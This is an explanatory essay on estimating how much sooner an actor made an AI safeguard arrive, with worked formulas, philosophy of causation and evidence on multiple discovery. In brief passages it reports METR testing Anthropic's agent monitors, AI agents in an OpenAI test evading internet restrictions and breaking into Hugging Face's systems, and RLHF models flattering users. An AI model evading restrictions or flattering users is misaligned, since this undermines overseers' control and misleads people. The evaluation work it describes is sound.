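# How much earlier did an actor make an AI safeguard arrive? Measuring credit as time gained

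## Safeguards that would have come anyway

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Six researchers, most of them at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, worked out its modern form in 2017. One of them, Paul Christiano, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that somebody would have done it sooner or later.

If he is right, the group's contribution was that AI developers had the method earlier than they otherwise would have. Measuring that contribution means working out how much earlier they had it and what the extra time was worth. The same applies to any AI safeguard that other people could have produced.

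### What a safeguard is, and who makes them

A safeguard is a technique, document, test or rule meant to make AI systems safer or more accountable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower term "technical safeguard", which covers methods for building safer models, such as RLHF; tools for monitoring and restraining a model in use, such as content filters; and tools for tracking AI out in the world, such as watermarks in generated images. Its list leaves out documents and laws, but the question of credit applies to them in the same way.

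AI developers produce many safeguards because they train the models. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Academics devise methods and test other people's. Non-profits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) test models and inspect companies. Governments make some practices legal duties, although most of the risk management that Bengio and colleagues surveyed was still voluntary at the start of 2026.

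Several of these actors often move at about the same time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), three leading developers put stronger safeguards on new models in the months before November 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. When three companies take much the same step within a few months, it is hard to say that the step depended on any one of them.

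### Three examples

After its first training, a language model predicts the next word of a web page, which is different from doing what a user asks. RLHF-based assistant training narrows the gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested the underlying idea on video games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and a "reward model" learned to predict their choices. If the reward model scores two clips a and b, it predicts that a person picks the first with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples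 of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked the model's own answers to some 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned the rankings, and OpenAI adjusted GPT-3 until its answers scored well with the reward model, which didn't require anyone to read each answer. The contractors preferred a model trained this way to the original GPT-3, even though the trained model was over 100 times smaller. A known weakness of the method is that human approval is an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and models trained on it sometimes flatter the user.

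A model card is a short, standard document in which a developer states what a model is for, how it did in tests and where its limits lie. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*; eight of the nine authors listed Google addresses and the ninth listed one at the University of Toronto. They asked for one or two pages under nine headings, including intended use, evaluation data, ethical considerations and caveats. They put most weight on test results for separate groups of people, and for combinations of groups, because an average can hide poor results for one group. Their example was commercial face recognition, which was already on sale when outside researchers showed that it made far more errors on darker-skinned women. The paper includes two finished examples of cards, one for a program that detects smiles and one for a program that detects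 abusive comments. Because a card leaves the model itself unchanged, it can only work by changing what buyers, regulators and the developer's own staff know about the model.

Third-party evaluation is testing by someone other than the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines evaluation broadly, to include any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations that run them. Usually, a developer lets an outside body send questions to a model over the internet shortly before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that these outsiders typically get limited access, technical information and time. A newer form gives the evaluator closer access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of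 the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Outside evaluation is also starting to enter law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to independent external evaluation, and an Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

All three safeguards had close precedents. Christiano and colleagues wrote that others had already considered their basic approach, and they cited experiments on learning from human feedback going back to 2009. Mitchell and colleagues compared model cards with several recent proposals for documenting datasets and with a reporting standard in medicine. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors have long worked on site in nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses. Such precedents make it hard to assume that nobody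 else would have produced the same safeguards, but they don't establish whether someone would have, and especially not when.

### Asking what would have happened

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had gone differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the standard account, which comes from David Lewis. Lewis wrote in 1973 that a cause makes a difference "from what would have happened without it." To find out what would have happened, we keep the world as it was until just before the event, remove the event with as small a change as possible, and work out what would have followed.

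Keeping the earlier past fixed matters a good deal for safeguards. If the model cards paper is removed, the earlier findings about biased face recognition remain, as does the embarrassment they caused. Those findings might have led someone else to write a similar proposal. An analyst who removes them too will give the paper too much credit.

People working on AI policy already reason this way about harm. Bengio and colleagues define the "marginal risk" of releasing a model, in their glossary, as the extent to which the release raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Credit for a safeguard is calculated the same way, by subtracting the benefit that would have come anyway.

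The simplest way to do the subtraction is an all-or-nothing test, which gives an actor full credit if the safeguard would not exist at all without it and no credit otherwise. The test is quick, and it stops an organisation from claiming everything that followed from its work merely because its work came first. But it gives the wrong answer in the situation Christiano described.

In an invented example, a university group publishes a test in January 2010 that reveals whether an AI system leaks private data. Without the group, a company would have published an equivalent test in January 2020. A charity publishes a standard form for reporting AI accidents on 1 March 2010, and without the charity, a government agency would have published much the same form on 11 March. Each safeguard prevents 100 harmful incidents a year. The university group's ten-year lead therefore prevents 1,000 incidents,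 while the charity's ten-day lead prevents about three. The all-or-nothing test gives both of them zero credit, because both safeguards would exist today without them.

Part of the trouble is that the question doesn't specify a date. Without the university group, the privacy test would not have existed in 2015, so someone asking then would have given the group full credit. Someone asking in 2021 would have given it none, because by then the test would have existed anyway, even though nothing about the group's work had changed. Using a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't fix this. An analyst who is 90% sure that a safeguard would have come anyway can sensibly account for the doubt by awarding a tenth of the credit, but would award the same tenth whether the safeguard arrived ten years early or ten days early.

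Philosophers call this problem preemption. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. So whether the bottle breaks does not depend on Suzy, yet nearly everyone would say that she broke it. David Lewis tried several solutions, including a 2000 account that considers how changes to one event would affect "whether, when, and how" another happens. Slightly changing Suzy's throw would change the shattering, but slightly changing Billy's would not.

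Critics objected that the repair counts too many things as causes. In Jonathan Bennett's example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain affects when the forest burns, so on Lewis's later theory it is one of the causes of the fire, which sounds absurd. Bennett thought it was common sense to call the rain a cause of the delay. That is enough for giving credit, because one can say that Christiano's group caused RLHF to arrive when it did and leave open whether the group "caused" RLHF. The "how" in Lewis's formula matters too, since a later substitute might also have been clumsier.

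The all-or-nothing test can also give too much credit. A commenter under Christiano's post imagined two founders of a company, neither of whom would have started it alone. Each was necessary, so each gets credit for the whole company, and the total is twice the credit there is to share. The March 2026 assessment at Anthropic may be an example, because it needed both an evaluator able to do the work and a company willing to give it access. Measuring credit in time does not fix the double counting, because both parties can still claim the same months, but it does limit each claim to those months rather than the whole safeguard.

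### From whether to when

Christiano made a similar switch in the discussion of his own post. Another participant had argued that the success of ChatGPT, the assistant that OpenAI built with RLHF, was worth some $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that it would be more reasonable to ask how much investment had moved forward in time, and by how long. The corresponding quantity for safeguards is the lead time, which is how much earlier a safeguard arrived than it would have without the actor. In the invented case the lead times are ten years and ten days, a difference that the all-or-nothing test doesn't measure.

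The first of two remaining questions is how to estimate a lead time. The date a safeguard arrived is on record, but the date it would have arrived without the actor has to be estimated, and the people best placed to do that are often the ones whose credit is at stake. The example assumed the second date. Real estimates have to rely on what rivals were doing, or on places that never received the actor's help.

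The second question is whether a lead of a few months matters. If the serious dangers from AI are ten years off, a safeguard that would have arrived within months anyway will be in place before them whoever produces it, and having it early prevents only whatever small harms would have happened in those months. But a few months can matter when the danger is closer. METR carried out its assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. That summer, AI agents in an internal test at OpenAI got around their restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI finding out what the agents had done. If outside evaluators had examined OpenAI's internal controls in the spring, they might have found the weakness before the agents did, or they might have missed it because they were looking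 at something else.

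## How to define the time gained

Lead time is L = T0 − T1. T1 is the date on which a safeguard reached some milestone, and T0, the no-actor date, is when it would have reached the same milestone if the actor had not worked on it. L is zero if somebody else would have got the safeguard there on the same day. It is negative if the actor delayed the safeguard, for instance by lobbying against a law that passed a year late as a result.

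### The choice of milestone

Most safeguards pass several milestones, and L can be very different for each one. For example, a start-up might devise a watermark for AI-generated images while a university group is close behind with the same idea.

| Milestone | Actual date | No-actor date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication | January 2020 | March 2020 | 2 months |
| First use in a product | January 2021 | January 2023 | 2 years |
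| Use by most leading developers | January 2024 | July 2024 | 6 months |
| Legal requirement | January 2026 | January 2026 | none |

The university group would have published almost as early, but it had no product to put the watermark in. Most developers waited until large customers demanded a watermark, and the start-up's example made that demand come only slightly sooner. The start-up did not affect the legislature's timetable.

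All four figures are correct, so an admirer of the start-up can quote two years and a critic can quote zero. Choosing the milestone before estimating anything guards against this. For harm prevented, the date of use is usually the right milestone, because a watermark prevents harm only if someone applies it. The publication date matters more for follow-on work, meaning later research or policy that could start only once the safeguard existed.

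### When the no-actor date is uncertain

T0 is a date in a history that didn't happen, so we can only assign probabilities to a range of possible dates. L then has a range of possible values too. The average of those values is a poor summary if there is any chance that the safeguard would never have arrived, because "never" is an infinite delay, and even a 1% chance of an infinite delay makes the average infinite. An actor whose safeguard had a 1% chance of never arriving without the actor's work would get the same average as one whose safeguard had a 99% chance.

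The median avoids this as long as the chance that the safeguard never appears is below one half. But the median barely reflects that chance. Two safeguards can have the same median delay even if one had a 1% chance of never appearing and the other had a 40% chance.

The capped average lead time is a better summary. The analyst picks a horizon of H years and counts every longer delay, including never, as H. To calculate it, suppose that with probability p nobody else would ever have produced the safeguard. Otherwise it had a constant chance rate r of arriving: if r is 1 per year, the chance of arrival in any given day is about 1 in 365, however long the wait has already lasted. The probability that the safeguard is still missing t years after the actual date is then e^(−rt). Adding up that probability over every moment from 0 to H gives the average capped delay in these cases, (1 − e^(−rH))/r.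 The "never" cases each contribute H. Together:

capped average lead time = pH + (1 − p)(1 − e^(−rH))/r

If p = 0.1, r = 1 and H = 5, the first term is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years and the second is 0.9 × (1 − 0.007), or about 0.9 years. The capped average is about 1.4 years, and more than a third of it comes from the one-in-ten chance that the safeguard would never have arrived without the actor. The median delay on the same assumptions is about ten months, so the actor probably gained less than a year even though the average is well above one.

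Raising H from 5 to 10 years lifts the average from 1.4 to 1.9 years, and raising it to 20 lifts the average to 2.9. By then nearly every rival version that was ever going to arrive has arrived, so each further year of horizon adds a tenth of a year. Doubling p to 0.2, with H back at 5, gives an average of 1.8 years. This sensitivity to p is a problem because p is the hardest of the three numbers to find evidence for. Rival efforts give some evidence about r, but much less about the chance that every rival gives up.

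The analyst chooses the horizon H, and a capped average means little unless the analyst states it. A sensible choice is the time after which having the safeguard would no longer change anything, perhaps because a law would have required it by then. The philosopher William MacAskill faced the same problem when valuing changes to the very long-term future. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* suggest assuming an end date for the universe, such as the disappearance of the last black hole, so that nothing lasts for ever. Assessing an AI safeguard requires an earlier date.

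The constant rate is also a simplification. If a rival already had an unpublished draft, the chance of arrival was high in the first few months and may have dropped afterwards. If the field was growing quickly, the chance rose each year, which makes very long delays less likely than the formula implies.

### From single dates to adoption curves

Safeguards spread over years, so a single arrival date leaves out the period when only some developers use one. An adoption curve shows the share of developers using a safeguard over time. The actor's contribution is the area between the actual curve and the one that would have occurred without the actor. If the curves show the number of developers instead of the share, the area is in developer-years of use.

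This also solves the problem of milestones, at least for adoption milestones. The horizontal gap between the curves at 50% is the lead time for adoption by half of developers, and the gap at 90% is the lead time for adoption by nine in ten. The area between the curves is the average gap across all adoption levels, multiplied by the number of developers.

People who evaluate animal charities have run into the same issue. They usually estimate the benefit of a campaign against cages by multiplying the number of caged hens by how many years sooner the campaign made the changeover end. Grilo (2026), in *Estimation of the benefits of accelerating welfare reforms*, points out that this works only if the campaign moved the whole curve of the changeover by the same amount. If there are a million hens and a campaign gets the last of them out of cages two years sooner, the usual method gives two million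 hen-years. But if farmers started the changeover when they would have anyway and only went faster, the area between the curves is a triangle, and the true figure is one million.

The same arithmetic applies to 20 AI developers who, without the actor, would have adopted a safeguard at a steady pace between January 2020 and January 2024. If the actor brings the end forward to January 2022 but does not change the start, the gain is 0.5 × 2 × 20 = 20 developer-years, whereas the usual method would give 40. If the actor also brings the start forward by a year, the gain is 0.5 × (1 + 2) × 20 = 30 developer-years.

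Looking only at the end date can also miss a contribution entirely. Suppose the keenest developers would have started in January 2020 regardless, and the most reluctant adopt only when a law forces them to in January 2024. The actor's work persuades the middle of the industry, so that half of developers have the safeguard by January 2021 instead of January 2023. The lead time is zero at the start and zero at the end, but the actor has still gained 20 developer-years. Grilo gives a formula for such cases. Divide the adopters into k equal stages, with adoption running at a steady pace within each, and write Δt0 for the gain at the start, Δt1 for the gain at the end of the first stage, and so on up to Δtk. For N adopters the area is:

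(Δt0 + 2Δt1 + 2Δt2 + … + 2Δt(k−1) + Δtk) / (2k) × N

The dates in between count double because each affects the stages before and after it. With two stages the weights are a quarter, a half and a quarter, which for the 20 developers gives 0.5 × 2 × 20 = 20. Grilo thinks one or two stages are usually enough. For AI safeguards, more than two are probably not worth the trouble, given how little anyone knows about the no-actor curve.

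An actor can help without bringing forward any date in the changeover. Grilo considers a campaign that temporarily slows the growth of the caged population. If the campaign lowers the peak by ΔN animals, and its effect builds up over Δt1 years and fades over Δt2 years, the gain is 0.5 × (Δt1 + Δt2) × ΔN. Similarly, if an actor's influence builds up over one year, fades over three, and at its peak keeps ten models from going on sale without a safeguard, the gain is 20 model-years, even though the industry as a whole adopts the safeguard no sooner.

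Counting developers gives a company with a hundred users the same weight as one with a hundred million, so for most purposes it would be better to count users or models. The curves may also level off at different heights. If 80% of developers eventually use the safeguard but only 60% would have done so without the actor, the lead time at 70% is not finite, and the analyst needs the horizon H again.

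### When the later version would have been different

Time gained alone is the wrong measure of credit if the rival's version would have been better or worse than the actor's. Suppose the actor's privacy test finds 40 leaks a year, and a rival's test would have come a year later and found 60 a year. If developers stay with whichever test they get first, the total after three years is 120 leaks with either test. After five years, the actor's test has found 200 and the rival's would have found 240, so the actor has made things worse despite a lead time of one year.

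Now suppose the rival's test would have found only 20 leaks a year. After five years, the actor's test would have found 120 more leaks than the rival's, 40 from the extra year and 80 from four years of using a better test. Crediting the actor with the lead time alone would miss two thirds of the benefit.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that developers stick with the test they have. If they would have switched to the better test as soon as the rival published it, the actor's year is a clear gain, with 40 fewer leaks. Formats and standards are probably harder to replace than techniques, because other people build forms, contracts and laws around them.

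Plotting the benefit per year on the vertical axis, instead of the share of adopters, accounts for both timing and quality. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* does this for humanity as a whole. It plots the value of humanity at each moment and measures the value of changing the future as the area between the original curve and the altered one. This requires that value can be at least roughly added up and that each part of it belongs to a particular time. Leaks found and accidents avoided meet both conditions well enough. But an analyst now has to guess how good a safeguard that never existed would have been, as well as when it would have appeared. Where there is no evidence about its quality, it's more honest to report only the lead time and say which safeguard was probably better.

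### Hastening and causing

Calling the rival's test a later version of the same safeguard takes a side in an old philosophical dispute. Philosophers disagree about whether an event would have been the same event if it had happened at another time, and about whether someone who only makes an event happen sooner causes it.

In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) concludes that there is no fixed answer to how much delay or change turns one event into another, because people haven't decided and ordinary language allows either answer. Without the hanging, for example, the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly would have died sooner or later anyway, but he would have died a different death. But when Lewis moved a seminar talk from October to December, he treated it as the same event. He postponed the talk instead of cancelling it because he wanted that very talk to take place.

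The lead time depends on how narrowly the analyst defines the safeguard. If a "model card" must have the nine headings that its inventors chose, perhaps nobody else would ever have written one, and the lead time is infinite. If any standard document about an AI system or its data counts, earlier proposals for documenting datasets already qualify, and there is no lead to measure. Lewis's conclusion suggests that looking for the correct definition is a waste of time. The analyst should state what the safeguard has to do, such as reporting test results separately for different groups of people, and count anything that does it.

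The philosopher L. A. Paul proposed in 1998 that one event causes another if, without the first, the second would have happened later or not at all. Under this definition, Suzy's rock is a cause of the bottle's breaking. Hastening an event counts as causing it but delaying it does not, so Bennett's December rain, which only delayed the forest fire, is not a cause of the fire.

Lewis thought the different treatment was a mistake and changed "later" to "at a different time"; Paul agreed. Lewis explained the common reluctance to call delayers causes by noting that a delayer often prevents an earlier version of the event that would have prevented the later one, and so also helps cause the later one. In Bennett's case, the rain prevented a January fire that would have burned the trees before February. People who say only that the rain prevented the fire overlook that it also brought about the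 later one.

Lewis added his own examples to the objection that his rule counts too many things as causes. A large dinner slows the absorption of poison and so changes the time of death. A distant planet pulls very slightly on Suzy's rock. He answered that people talk as if causation were all or nothing "when really it is a big difference of degree." One can disagree with this as an account of the word "cause" and still think it is right for giving credit, because lead time is a matter of degree. It is positive for those who hasten a safeguard, negative for those who delay it, and negligible for influences as slight as the planet's.

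### Lead time as a share of the whole

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) includes a related measure for studying the long-run effects of present choices. It splits the value of a state of affairs into significance (its average value per unit of time) and persistence (how long it lasts). Contingency is how much of that value depends on a particular decision or event.

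Published summaries define contingency in opposite ways. An AI-generated abstract of the work by MacAskill and colleagues defines it as the share of the duration attributable to the event. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency*, a forum post explaining the idea, defines it as the share of the time one would expect anyway. Only the abstract's definition can work as a multiplier, because under the post's definition an action that made no difference would have a contingency of 100% and get full credit.

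Suppose a safeguard prevents 100 incidents a year and stays in use for 20 years. Without the actor, it would have arrived two years later and gone out of use on the same date. Its contingency is 2/20, or 10%, and the value attributable to the actor is 100 × 20 × 0.1 = 200 incidents prevented. Multiplying 100 incidents a year by the two-year lead gives the same number. The two methods agree whenever both versions would end on the same date, because contingency is then the lead time divided by the persistence (the time in use), and the persistence cancels out when the two are multiplied.

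The two measures carry the same information if one also knows how long the safeguard lasts. The percentage alone can mislead. A one-year lead is a contingency of 25% for a safeguard that lasts four years and 1% for one that lasts a hundred, even if both prevent the same number of incidents in that year. Contingency is a better fit for MacAskill's historical questions, where the alternative may be that something never happens. Contingency is then 100%, whereas the time gained would be infinite and need a cap.

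What We Owe The Future warns in a note that when the three factors are uncertain, one can't average each separately and then multiply the averages. Suppose there is an even chance that a safeguard lasts 2 years and nobody else would have produced it, or that it lasts 20 years and would have come a year later anyway. The time attributable to the actor is 2 years in the first case and 1 year in the second, an average of 1.5. Multiplying the average persistence, 11 years, by the average contingency, 52.5%, gives 5.8 years. MacAskill did not think this hugely important for his book, but it could be for safeguards, because the ideas that last longest may well be the ones that several people were bound to have.

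MacAskill and colleagues present the framework as a useful heuristic and expect other versions to suit some situations better. For safeguards that several actors were already working on, lead time seems the better choice because it makes the number of months explicit.

### Why lead times do not add up

Suppose two charities, Alder and Birch, each campaign for outside testing of AI models, and most leading developers adopt it by 1 June 2021. If only one of the charities had campaigned, whichever it was, those developers would have adopted it by 29 June. If neither had campaigned, they would not have done so until June 2025. Each charity has a lead time of four weeks, and together they have a lead time of four years.

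The arithmetic is correct. If either Alder or Birch is removed, the other remains as a backup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case with the same structure, in which two assassins take aim at a dictator and one holds back on seeing the other fire. The dictator would have died if either had acted alone, and lived if neither had acted. Lewis set aside cases in which two candidates have an equal claim to be a cause, because it is unclear whether each is a cause or neither is. He noted that the combination can still be called a cause.

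The sum can also be too large, as it was for the two founders who each got credit for the whole company. If outside testing had needed both Alder's method and Birch's contacts, each charity could claim the full four years.

Economists have a standard method for dividing a joint result, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Each party's share is the amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If Alder joins first, it adds four years less four weeks. If it joins after Birch, it adds four weeks. Its average is two years, and so is Birch's, so the two shares add up to four years. The method is reasonable for sharing out a prize, but it is a poor guide to what a donor's money achieves, because the two years do not describe what would have happened in any alternative history. A donor who supports Alder when Birch already has its funding would gain four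 weeks. A foundation that pays for both charities, and without which neither would exist, can claim the full four years.

When the milestone is first publication, a group that comes second has a lead time of zero, however hard it worked. Lewis describes a similar case in which two terrorists plant unreliable bombs on two aircraft and only one goes off. The other bomb made a headline about an airline disaster more likely, but it did not cause the headline. Likewise, the losing group made the safeguard more certain to arrive, but did not make it arrive sooner. The group's expected lead time was still above zero when it began, because nobody knew who would finish first. That expected figure is the one to use when deciding what to fund, while a history needs the actual lead time.

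An actor's lead time depends on what else would disappear without that actor. The four-week figure for Alder assumes that Birch's campaign owed nothing to Alder's ideas, staff, money or publicity. If Birch's founders had got the idea from an Alder pamphlet, removing Alder would also remove Birch's campaign, and Alder's lead time would be four years.

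## Estimating the missing date from rival efforts

The best evidence about the no-actor date T0 is usually what other people were doing at the time. If two other groups had nearly finished the same safeguard, it would probably have arrived within months without the actor, but if nobody else had started, it might have taken ten years or never arrived. Scholars have collected this kind of evidence for about a century, though mostly to settle whether inventions are inevitable.

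### How often people make the same discovery

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, opens *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* with this case and adds others, including the light bulb, the jet engine and the integrated circuit.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases. Kelly (2010) reports that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have run the first electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any one inventor.

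The sociologist Robert Merton, who later assembled 264 cases, argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. The legal scholar Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost every significant new technology came from two or more independent teams at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions were often accidents.

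This evidence is little help in estimating lead times. Some of the gaps were very short, and Kelly mentions three chemistry discoveries that different people made within about a month of each other. But in most of the 148 cases, different people made the same discovery or invention within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, a second-hand account. A nine-year gap fits the claim that an invention was inevitable, but it would be a very long lead time.

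The lists also group unequal achievements under one invention. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly cites a history that names 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. Edison's contribution was a complete lighting system that he could sell, so the 23 earlier bulbs are better evidence about the milestone of first invention than about first widespread use.

More seriously, a list of coincidences can't show how common coincidences are. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that started from all the discoveries in a field instead of the famous ones. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, about 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had happened with their current project. Since the average project is about half finished, Clancy doubles that figure to estimate a risk of about 2.5% per project.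 Studies of protein research and evolutionary medicine suggest similar rates. The rate was far lower at the US patent office, which had 1,329 formal disputes over who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million patents.

Clancy then converts the risk of losing a race into the chance that someone else would eventually have made the discovery. If a project takes a year and the risk is 2–3%, the chance that nobody else publishes in a given year is 97–98%. The chance that nobody else publishes for 20 years is that figure raised to the 20th power, or 54–67%. If the annual risk is 10%, the chance of a 20-year gap is 12%. The average wait for someone else to publish is about 40 years at an annual risk of 2.5% and about ten years at 10%.

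Clancy thinks the higher rate is plausible for important ideas, because more people look for them. Papers on protein structures that two teams had raced to solve received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for other structures. The ideas most likely to lack a backup are therefore those whose importance became clear only afterwards. Several groups are probably working on any safeguard that responds to a widely reported scandal, but there may be only one working on a problem that hardly anyone has noticed.

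Luck also affects how many people make a discovery. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that the number of independent discoverers roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that random, unconnected events produce. If the average is one discoverer per idea, 37% of ideas have none, 37% have exactly one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. These differences arise even though every idea in the model is equally easy to find, so a lone discoverer is weak evidence that nobody else could have made the discovery, and three discoverers are weak evidence that it was inevitable.

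### Discoveries that nobody else was near

Participants in a 2024 online discussion tried to name discoveries that nobody else had been close to making. One suggestion was Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information. The nearest earlier work, notably Harry Nyquist's, was 20 years older and lacked Shannon's central ideas. Nobody seemed to have come much closer in between.

Someone in the same discussion put forward Einstein's special relativity, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics but had not seen what it meant. Others disagreed and quoted Einstein, who later wrote that the theory was "ripe for discovery in 1905". Someone also questioned Shannon's case, arguing that his field may have been ready for his theory and that anyone close behind had no reason to finish once he had published it.

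This doubt applies to any discovery that became famous at once, but not to those that other researchers didn't hear about. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866 to almost no notice, and other scientists rediscovered them in 1900, so his lead time for first publication was about 34 years. His lead time for use by other biologists was probably close to zero, because they took up his laws only once they were rediscovered.

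Political barriers can have the same effect as neglect. Clancy says Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. So even if people have been able to make a discovery for 20 years, there is no guarantee that anyone will make it.

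### From a list of rivals to a date

For a particular safeguard, the general rates are only a starting point, and the analyst has to find out who was working on it. Suppose a consultancy publishes a tool in January 2020 that keeps a tamper-proof record of everything an AI system does on a company's computers. The analyst searches papers, grant records, patent applications and job advertisements, interviews people in the field, and finds six other efforts.

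Some of the six must be excluded because they depended on the consultancy. Two of its former engineers founded a start-up to build a similar tool, and a charity began work after hearing a talk by the consultancy. Neither would have started without it. A student had described the idea in 2017 without any help, but had since taken a job in another field. The student's note shows that others could think of the idea, but it was not going to lead to a tool.

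The remaining rivals are a university laboratory, a software company and a government institute. To compare them, the analyst places each on a common scale, such as idea, funded team, working prototype, trial with real users, and publication. The analyst uses each rival's position in January 2020, because later progress may reflect what it learned from the consultancy. At that time, the laboratory and the company had prototypes, and the institute had a funded team.

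Next, each rival needs an arrival rate, which the analyst can base on how long similar projects took to get from the same stage to publication. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose at first that each of the three needed another three years on average. Each then has a rate r of one third per year. If the rate is constant, the probability that a given rival is still unfinished after t years is e^(−rt). The probability that all k rivals are unfinished is that number multiplied by itself k times, or e^(−krt), so the group behaves like a single rival with rate kr. The expected wait for whoever finishes first is:

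expected wait = 1/(kr)

With k = 3 and r = 1/3, the average wait is one year, so the average no-actor date is January 2021. There is a 37% chance that the date would have been later than that, and a 5% chance that the wait would have been longer than three years.

When the rates differ, the analyst adds them up. If the company needed one more year on average, the laboratory two and the institute four, the rates are 1, 1/2 and 1/4 per year. The total is 1.75 per year, so the expected wait is about seven months. The company alone would have taken a year on average, so the two slower rivals shorten the expected wait by about five months.

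Each extra rival shortens the wait by less than the one before. If each rival needs three years, the wait is 36 months with one rival, 18 with two, 12 with three and nine with four. Overlooking a rival is therefore a bigger mistake when the list is short. The analyst can allow for unknown rivals by adding a small rate for them, such as Clancy's 10% a year for important ideas. With three known rivals, this shortens the wait by only about a month. With none, the 10% rate alone would give a wait of ten years.

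### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that finishing times depend heavily on luck. If three rivals each take three years on average, the first can finish sooner because one of them is likely to be lucky. But if each project took exactly three years, three rivals would finish no sooner than one. For a rival with a finished draft or a fixed launch date, it is better to use its expected finish date directly and keep the formula for projects at an earlier stage.

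The rivals must also be independent of each other. If all three were waiting for a chip that went on sale in January 2022, none could have finished before then, however many there were. If each rival has a 30% chance of abandoning the work, and their reasons are unrelated, the chance that all three do is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If one foundation funds all three and might lose interest, the chance could be close to 30%. The chance that all three give up is the probability of "never" in the capped average, so a common funder can lengthen the lead time considerably.

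Another problem is that people work faster when they have competition. *Race to the Bottom*, by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, models a scientist who can improve a result by waiting but risks losing the race. In the model, the most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them and produce lower-quality work. Data on protein structures fit this prediction, and Stein (2021) adds that the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

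Removing the actor may also slow down its rivals. If the three rivals in the example would each have taken four years without competition from the consultancy, the expected wait rises from 12 months to 16. Ignoring this makes the actor's lead time look too short. But the later version might have been better because of the extra time.

### What happened to the teams that came second

The winner's result changes what the runner-up does, so the date the runner-up finished is not a straightforward substitute for the formula. Hill and Stein (2025) measured this effect in structural biology in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*.

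Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to upload each structure to a public database, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The database keeps the entry secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which two or more teams had uploaded structures of the same or a very similar protein before any of the entries became public, so the teams had finished their structures without seeing each other's.

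They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of the projects in their data. In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. Irvine overtook Leiden and uploaded its structure one week earlier, so its lead time was about a week for finishing the structure and about two months for making it public.

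The losers had already done the work, and about 85% of them still published it, compared with 88% of the winners. On average, the losers' structures became public about four months after the winners'. Hill and Stein deliberately picked the closest races, so four months isn't a typical lead time for structural biology. In the other 95% of projects, they found no rival that close behind.

Hill and Stein also studied teams that had collected their data but had not yet uploaded a structure when a rival's became public. On average, these teams released their own results 2.1 years after the winner. After adjusting for differences between teams, Hill and Stein found that these teams spent about 1.4 years longer on their projects than losers who had already uploaded. They also put more structures into each paper, and their titles were less likely to mention structure and more likely to mention function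 or mechanism. They were more likely to work out a new structure from a known, similar one.

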